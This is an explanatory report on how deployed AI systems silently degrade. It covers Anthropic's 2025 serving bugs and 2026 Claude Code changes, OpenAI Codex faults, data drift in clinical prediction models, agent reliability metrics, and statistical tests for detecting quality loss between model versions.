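A fault that only lowers quality produces ordinary-looking text and no error code. Rerouting traffic can make such a fault worse, as happened at Anthropic in 2025.

### Three bugs at once

In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's model Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three separate bugs. The company runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. It sells access through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

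Starting on August 5, the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming million-token context window. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic doesn't explain why the servers handled short requests badly.

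About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 messages each and 0.8% of the messages are misrouted. If each message were routed independently, about 55% of users would get at least one bad answer, mostly just one or two. With perfect stickiness, eight users would get 100 bad answers each and the other 992 would get none. The average is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing a few users would be certain that the model had collapsed while the rest saw nothing wrong.

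The second bug, a misconfiguration of the TPU servers, began on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes an early notice in which the company said the decline in Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. He thought the case notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

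### The bug behind the workaround

The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. An earlier problem with numerical precision had hidden it.

Claude's software normally picks each token at random from the most probable ones, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 99%. When the temperature setting is zero, it should always pick the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped that token.

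The model computes probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the part of the TPU that processes them works natively with 32 bits. To save time, the compiler may therefore run some operations at 32 bits and leave others at 16. Two operations that should identify the same token as the most probable can then give different results.

An invented example shows how a token can vanish. Suppose the best token has a probability of 0.4010.

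1. One operation looks for the highest probability at 32 bits and finds 0.4010.
2. Another operation holds the same probability in BF16, where the nearest available value is 0.4004.
3. The software keeps only tokens whose probability is at least the maximum. Since 0.4004 is less than 0.4010, it throws out the best token.

The engineers added a workaround for temperature zero. On August 26, 2025, they released a rewrite of the sampling code that dealt with the precision problem itself, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. The workaround had also been masking a fault in a different operation, approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly. The operation is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

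In the terms used by Avižienis and colleagues, the compiler bug was a dormant fault that a repair elsewhere activated. Its effects depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The company confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code on that model on September 4. It rolled back the code on Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports consistent with the bug, and on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though its engineers never reproduced the fault on that model. They then switched to an exact search for the most probable tokens and moved some operations to 32-bit precision. The exact search had once been too slow, but by then it slowed the system only slightly.

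### Why the tests missed the bugs

Anthropic had run benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token may not change the final result. Another was noise. If accuracy is normally 80% and falls to 40% on misrouted requests, a misrouting rate of 0.8% lowers the average by 0.3 points, while chance typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points. At a rate of 16%, the drop would be 6.4 points and easy to see, but only if the test was routed the same way as users' requests. The company has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

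Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a routine load-balancing change. Anthropic announced on September 12, 38 days after the first bug appeared, that it had found the causes and deployed mitigations, according to its public log, *Model output quality* (2025).

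### Claude Code in spring 2026

The three changes that led to the Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026 were made to the product around the model, not to the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how each change got past the company's checks.

The first was a deliberate trade-off. At high reasoning effort, the model sometimes took so long to respond that the screen seemed frozen. Internal tests suggested that medium effort would be much faster and only slightly worse on most tasks, so the company made it the default on March 4. It added notices telling users they could switch back, but most kept the default. The company reversed the decision on April 7.

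The second change was meant to save money by deleting the model's old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, but a bug deleted it on every later turn as well. Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning in the history, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. The service also caches text it has already processed, but the cache expires when a session is idle. The service would then have to process the history again anyway, and dropping old reasoning would make that request cheaper. Because of the bug, the tool kept only the latest block of reasoning for the rest of the session, and the model went on editing files with less and less record of its reasons. If the user sent a message in the middle of a task, even the reasoning for that task disappeared.

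Each deletion also changed the history, so the cached text no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them, a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. They later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

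The third change, on April 16, added a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. That single result is weak evidence of how much worse the models became at ordinary work.

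| Fault or change | Active | Claude models | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, 2025 | August 5 to mid-September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output, 2025 | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Some requests through the company's own API |
| Compiler bug, 2025 | August 26 to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Some requests through the company's own API |
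| Lower reasoning effort, 2026 | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
| Lost reasoning, 2026 | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions idle for over an hour |
| Brevity instruction, 2026 | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Claude Code users of these models |

All three faults of 2025 overlapped for about a week. In 2026 only the first two overlapped, and the third began six days after the second ended. Someone who used Opus 4.6 at the default effort and often left sessions idle would have seen two declines in March, a recovery in early April and another decline on April 16. A user who had chosen high effort and never took long breaks would have seen no decline until April 16.

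The 2025 bugs affected the API, but in 2026 the API worked normally. Running the same task through both the API and Claude Code would therefore have helped to show that the 2026 problem was in the product, provided the test used the default settings and included an idle session.

### OpenAI's search for a similar decline

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults rather than a single large one. Some older machines gave slightly worse results, so the team took them out of service. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may pick made the model switch languages mid-sentence, similar to the corrupted output seen in Claude. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and rewrote it, which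 was risky if something interrupted it in between.

The team also found that two extra line breaks in the part of each request that describes the available tools had not affected performance, and neither had two months of changes to the prompts. To reduce the number of possible configurations, the engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off.

One cause had more to do with how people used Codex than with faults. When the context is nearly full, Codex has the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. A growing share of sessions included compaction, and users were also connecting more outside tools. Average results could therefore get worse even if nobody changed the model or the servers.

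Neither company has said how much output quality declined for its users overall. Newer models have had such faults too. In September 2026, Tibo announced that the Codex team had worked with users to find and fix several quality defects affecting GPT-6 Astra, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026).

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Codex users are connecting more outside tools, which is a form of drift. P(x) describes how often each kind of input x arrives, and P(y given x) describes how likely each answer y is to be right for a particular input. Either can change while the model stays the same.

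Suppose a model is 95% accurate on one group of users and 70% accurate on another. If the first group sends 90% of the requests, overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

If the groups later send equal numbers of requests, overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, although the model's accuracy on each group is unchanged. Overall accuracy can also fall to 82.5% if the correct answers change.

| Situation | Share of requests, first and second group | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group | Overall |
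|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 90% and 10% | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
| P(x) has changed | 50% and 50% | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| P(y given x) has changed | 90% and 10% | 84% | 69% | 82.5% |

If the mix has changed, the old training examples are still correct, and the developer mainly needs more from the second group. If the right answers have changed, some of the old examples are now wrong.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) adds a category called label shift, in which the answers become more or less common. For example, a test might detect 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flag 10% of healthy people. If 10% of patients have the disease, half of those flagged are ill. If only 2% have it, 16% of those flagged are ill. P(y given x), here the probability that a flagged patient is ill, has also changed, even though the test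 and the disease are the same.

In practice, the categories often occur together. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) gives the example of new hospital coding standards, which can change both a model's inputs and the definition of the outcome it predicts.

### Early evidence of drift

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) simulated what happens when nobody retrains a model. The study used four standard kinds of model and 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, clinic waiting times and share prices. Each model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for a randomly chosen later date. In 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, the predictions got worse as the model aged.

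The figure doesn't measure how far each combination declined, and some declined only mildly. Others kept a reasonable typical error but became less predictable. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of good results, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* cites the study to support the claim that most clinical models lose substantial effectiveness within years. That claim goes further than the study's evidence, because the study's only medical data concerned delays to examinations.

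A fixed model's average error can change only if the inputs or the right answers change. Vela and colleagues chose data without abrupt changes and concluded that drift alone doesn't explain ageing. Their results are better read as showing that one model can depend on a pattern whose change is too subtle to notice in the data, while another model on the same data doesn't.

The best-known hospital case is from April 2020, when the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but COVID-19 brought in many patients whose fever came from a virus, so the model raised false alarms.

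*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the same model's alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. That drop alone would have raised the share to about 14%, but the number of alerts also rose by 43%. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

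Slower drift can also make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 intensive care patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period.

### Models in use since 2025

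*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The study separates two aspects of performance, AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

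| Model | AUROC before launch | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, later | Slope before launch | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

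With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of 73%, and a predicted 5% corresponds to 11%. The model can still rank patients well, but a hospital that treats everyone above a fixed predicted risk will treat the wrong number of patients. In the first two models, the slope fell noticeably within six months while AUROC barely moved. The scan model's ranking ability, by contrast, declined early and fell furthest.

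Hospitals launch models that did well in validation, so part of the first drop could reflect lucky validation results, but luck can't explain why all four kept declining afterward.

The decline was more closely associated with how data reached the models than with who the patients were. For the intensive-care model, missing inputs had a standardised association of −0.42 with the calibration slope, compared with −0.05 for patient demographics. The missing inputs were mostly recent measurements, results of unfinished laboratory tests and notes staff had not yet completed. These are correlations from four models in one organisation, but the pattern held when Kopanitsa left out any one of the models.

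*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) also links hospital routines to model performance. The study simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the numbers of BNP and D-dimer blood tests changed. AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the change in BNP testing, and by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases after the change in D-dimer testing. Doctors order a test when they suspect something, so the presence of a test in a record is informative whatever its result, and what it indicates changes when ordering habits change.

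Changes that seem important may have little or no detectable effect. Finlayson and colleagues list the adoption of more sensitive troponin tests, which detect heart damage, as a likely cause of trouble for models. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when two of the Toronto hospitals adopted such a test. They did detect one during the pandemic's first wave, in April 2020, but not for the pandemic as a whole. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that the AUROC of a model that predicts death after surgery fell only modestly in live use.

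A call centre provides a clearer case of a change in P(y given x). *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. After the centre changed its staffing, models trained on earlier calls scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on the same scale as AUROC. A score below 0.5 means that callers rated more likely to hang up tended to be less likely to do so. Adding operational measures to the inputs raised two of the old models to 0.72 and 0.55, still below the same kinds of model trained on newer data, the best of which scored 0.77. The improvement suggests that the relationship between inputs and outcomes seemed to change partly because the inputs left out the conditions that had changed.

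Evidence from routine use is still scarce. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the clinic, found few reports of practical experience with monitoring such systems.

Apparent drift can also come from a model's success. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deterioration, and the doctors it alerts prevent half of the 40 expected cases. The recorded rate is then 20%, so the model's estimate appears to be twice the true risk. Kopanitsa acknowledges that using a system can influence the recorded outcomes. If the hospital retrained the model on those records without accounting for the treatment, the model would learn that such patients are fairly safe and might stop sending the alerts that had led doctors to treat them.

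## Measuring reliability separately from capability

Monitoring usually tracks an average, such as accuracy or AUROC, but people who rely on a system also need to know whether it will succeed every time and which tasks it will fail.

### Once, on average or every time

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p, and its tries are independent. Over k tries,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

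chance that every try succeeds = pᵏ.

With p = 0.9 and eight tries, the system is almost certain to succeed at least once, but it passes all eight only 43% of the time. The chance of at least one success is what matters to a programmer who can generate eight drafts and keep one that works, but a company whose agent handles eight refunds unchecked has to plan for only a 43% chance that all eight are correct.

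Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that averages also hide differences between tasks. As with the invoice sorter, reliability depends on whether the errors keep falling on the same tasks. Two systems might each try 100 tasks eight times and pass 90% of the tries on average. If one always fails the same ten tasks, it passes all eight tries on the other 90, while a system with a 90% chance of passing each try does so on only about 43.

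Real systems usually fall between failing equally often on every task and always failing the same tasks. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for agents, reports that one agent completed 81.6% of simulated retail tasks in a single try but only 56.1% in all four tries. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.816⁴, or 44%, so the agent must have failed more often on some tasks than on others.

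Repeated tries also make an average more precise, but only up to a point. For M tasks with N tries each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average as

(B + W/N) / M,

where B measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and W how much results vary between tries at the same task. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance at three-quarters of tasks and an 80% chance at the rest. On a test of 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points with one try per task and 3.2 with five. It never falls below 2.6, however many tries the agent gets, because the test still covers only 100 tasks.

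### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics for AI agents.

| Dimension | How the study measures it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs |
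| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, reformatted data or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the confidence an agent states after each task matches its results |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. The study used only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors.

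To measure outcome consistency, the study runs each task five times and calculates (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It then averages this value across all tasks.

| Share of runs that succeed | Calculation | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1)² | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0² | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6² | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1² | 1 |

A system that always fails gets the same perfect consistency score as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues want this because it keeps consistency separate from accuracy, but a high score is desirable only if accuracy is high too. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, the least accurate agent is 16.7% accurate but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. The three most consistent agents in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* have accuracies between 20% and 35%.

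Agents scored high on robustness to tool faults and reformatted data, so there is little room for improvement there. They were less robust to reworded instructions, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may search for the wrong thing.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the failures. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, on the same scale as AUROC. Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA has not. The tracker's most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores only 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than guessing. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the same framework to CORE-Bench, in which agents try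 to reproduce published research. No agent's confidence seemed to separate right from wrong results better than guessing.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

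### Whether reliability lags behind capability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On their tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Accuracy and reliability still rise together, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents, so the claim is only that reliability has improved more slowly.

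That pace is hard to compare across different scales. One way to compare it is to calculate how much of the older model's distance from a perfect score the newer model has closed. The table does this for two OpenAI models, using scores from Princeton's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Share of the shortfall closed |
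|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.603 | 0.795 | 48% |
| Overall reliability | 0.807 | 0.885 | 40% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 | 17% |
| Predictability | 0.695 | 0.844 | 49% |
| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 | 65% |

By this measure, overall reliability almost kept up with accuracy, and only consistency clearly lagged. The comparison covers one pair of models on 26 tasks, so small differences mean little. The evidence for a lag is stronger on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

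The choice of metric also affects the result. Outcome consistency does not improve when an agent goes from consistently failing a task to consistently completing it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as success on every repeated run, so the same change would count as a large gain.

The predictability score, by contrast, rewards accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always states 90% confidence scores 0.35 if it is right 20% of the time and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time. The higher accuracy more than doubles its score, although the agent is no better at recognising its own failures.

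Scores also depend on the details of the formula. An earlier version of the study gave a task zero for outcome consistency unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five scored 0, compared with 0.36 under the corrected formula. Scores in that version ranged from 30% to 75%. The tracker's corrected scores range from 55% to 87%, though its set of models has also changed.

The evidence for a lag is therefore strongest for consistency and discrimination on open-ended tasks, and weaker for the overall score. In *New Paper*, a post about the earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they chose their metrics before running the experiments but accept that the choice is partly subjective. They also concede that reliability may be improving quickly even if it lags. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, although they expect each tenfold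 cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

They also consider whether high enough accuracy would solve the problem. They would want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy from agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences. An agent with 99.9% accuracy has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent tasks without an error, so showing with 95% confidence that an agent is at least that accurate takes about 3,000 tasks without an error. For 99.999%, it takes about 300,000.

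### Simple questions asked repeatedly

The newest models in that study date from spring 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, 16 of them released since late July, on questions that most people find easy. In one, the models were given a picture of coffee mugs and had to count those in front with no steam rising from them.

The test has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Every model answered each prompt six times without tools. From those answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four prompts four times.

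A family with one wrong answer among its 24 scores only one-third. There are 15 ways to choose four answers out of six, and only five of them leave out the wrong one.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries at a prompt | All four tries at a prompt | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
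| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% over whole families of prompts. Hardly any of GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall came from answers changing between runs, since it got almost as many prompts right every time as it did at least once. If its errors had been spread randomly, it would have passed about 70% of families instead of 92.4%. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

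Errors that repeat can still be hard to foresee. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family of four prompts, it usually answered the other three correctly on every try. In one family, made up of variants of a question about space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, but the models rarely failed the other three. A user who saw a model answer a similar question correctly would have had little warning of the error.

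Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that at least one model had already failed, so the scores don't measure error rates in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more consistent. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question only once and nobody tried the variants. If each answer independently had a 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time.

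The type of question matters too. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The test also counts refusals as failures. Without refusals and a few answers that ran out of space, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% over whole families.

### Failure counts and the amount of use

A benchmark has a known number of tries, but public reports of AI failures often leave out how much people used the system. Without this, failure counts can rank systems in the wrong order, as they would have with Waymo and Zoox. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident stories to classify causes, not to estimate rates. For rates, they would divide failures by exposure, such as miles for a car, or hours of work or tool calls for an agent.

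Exposure alone doesn't show whether a rate is improving. Pan and colleagues tested for improvement in the same self-driving car records, which cover four companies. They modelled the expected number of exits from autonomous mode in month t as

miles driven × exp(a + bt),

where a negative b means that exits per mile are falling. The simplest version assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A month with nine expected exits would then typically vary by about three. Real counts often vary more, for instance because exits come in clusters or a company changes its routes.

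Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that the model assumes, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error of b by the square root of the variance ratio. The 95% intervals in the table use these adjusted standard errors.

| Company | Variance relative to the simple model | Change in exits per mile, each month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
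| Cruise | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo's estimated b was −0.021, a fall of 2.1% a month, which would cut its rate by almost 40% over the two years. In the simple model, the standard error was 0.011, which puts the estimate close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The adjustment raises the standard error to 0.016, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. It could also be real, and Pan and colleagues recommend that Waymo keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the adjustment.

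### When capability and reliability move apart

A system can lose capability and become more reliable at the work it still does. Suppose an agent attempts all of a firm's 100 tasks, with a 95% chance of success at each. After a change, it accepts only 60 of them, with a 99.9% chance of success at each, and passes the other 40 to a person. It now completes about 60% of the firm's tasks instead of 95%, but its chance of completing 20 accepted tasks in a row has risen from 36% to 98%.

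This works only if the agent accepts the right tasks. Its stated confidence may be a poor guide to which tasks to accept, as the discrimination scores show, and its success on similar tasks may be a poor guide too. A fixed rule that the firm has tested, such as accepting only invoices from listed suppliers, is easier to check.

Reliability can also fall while the best-case score barely changes. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from maximum to low, it got at least one of 16 answers right in 99.3% of families, down from 100%. But its accuracy on single tries fell from 91.7% to 79.3%, and the share of families in which it got all 16 answers right fell from 67.6% to 35.3%. The weights were the same at both settings, as they were when Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code.

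The damage also depended on the task and the model. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score over whole families fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well overall at low effort as at its highest setting. An operator who wants to reduce reasoning therefore needs to test the model on the work it will do.

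## Detecting that a system has got worse

A lower test score is not yet evidence of decline, because rounding alone can change some of a model's answers to the same questions.

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this noise. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions, then ran it again with the same command, with different serving software, on one GPU instead of eight, or on an older type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although in theory none of these changes affects the answers. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.2 points, but on one of the six benchmarks it rose by 0.5. The paper also cites research in which the accuracy of reasoning models moved by up to nine points for similar reasons.

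### Comparing versions question by question

Suppose an old version of a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a new version answers 780. These totals don't show which questions each version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 160 |

The versions disagree on 100 questions, with 60 losses and 40 gains. The other 900 questions carry no information about which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least b losses among n disagreements is then

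p = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = b to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 60 losses out of 100, p is 2.8%, which is below the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, which Kübler and colleagues adapted from a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It is one-sided because it looks only for declines.

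If the operator treated the two scores as coming from different sets of questions, p would be about 14%, and the operator would dismiss the drop as noise. The value of p also depends on how many answers changed. If 110 answers went from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by the same two points, but p would be 9%, because a difference of 20 is more likely to arise by chance when more answers change.

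The same reasoning gives the number of questions a test needs. If d is the share of questions on which the versions disagree and δ is the loss in accuracy, a test at 5% significance has an 80% chance of detecting the loss with about

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / δ²

questions. With disagreement on 10% of questions and a loss of one point, N is about 6,200. For two independent sets of questions and an accuracy near 50%, d becomes 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so each version needs about 31,000.

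| Loss to detect | Paired, 3% disagreement | Paired, 10% disagreement | Independent, per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 460 | 1,500 | 7,700 |
| 1 point | 1,900 | 6,200 | 31,000 |
| 0.3 points | 21,000 | 69,000 | 343,000 |

Questions on which two versions agree don't help to compare them, so an operator can save money by dropping questions whose results rarely change. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness turned on, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions contained 86% of the disagreements caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by an 8-bit cache. The shortened test no longer measures overall accuracy, but it compares versions almost as well at little more than half the cost.

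### How firm a loss of 0.3 points is

Kübler and colleagues then tested compressed versions of several models. The table shows some of their results, with p calculated from all the benchmarks pooled.

| Model and change | Change in accuracy, points | Disagreement | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
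| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |

Simple rules do worse. Ignoring any drop of two points or less would miss every loss in the table. Counting disagreement of 5% or more as damage would wrongly flag the 8-bit floating-point version of the smaller model and miss both losses in the larger one.

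The paper's headline claim, that the method can confidently detect a loss of 0.3 points, is based on the last row and is too strong. Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways: pooling all the questions, looking for the worst drop on any one benchmark, and merging the benchmarks' separate p-values. They flag a model if any of the three results is below 5%, so the chance of flagging an undamaged model could be as high as 15%. For the 70B model with the 8-bit cache, the three results were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. Correcting the smallest for the three attempts gives 7.5%, which is above the 5% threshold. The loss is still plausible, because the same change clearly harmed the 8B model, but confirming it would require a fresh set of questions. By the formula above, the pooled test had only about a two in three chance of detecting a true loss of 0.3 points.

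A significant result also does not show what caused the drop. The 70B model's accuracy fell from 57% to 18% when its weights were compressed to 4 bits. The loss was much less severe when the researchers tried a few questions in different serving software, so most of it probably came from a bug in the original software, not from the compression.

### Watching for decline every day

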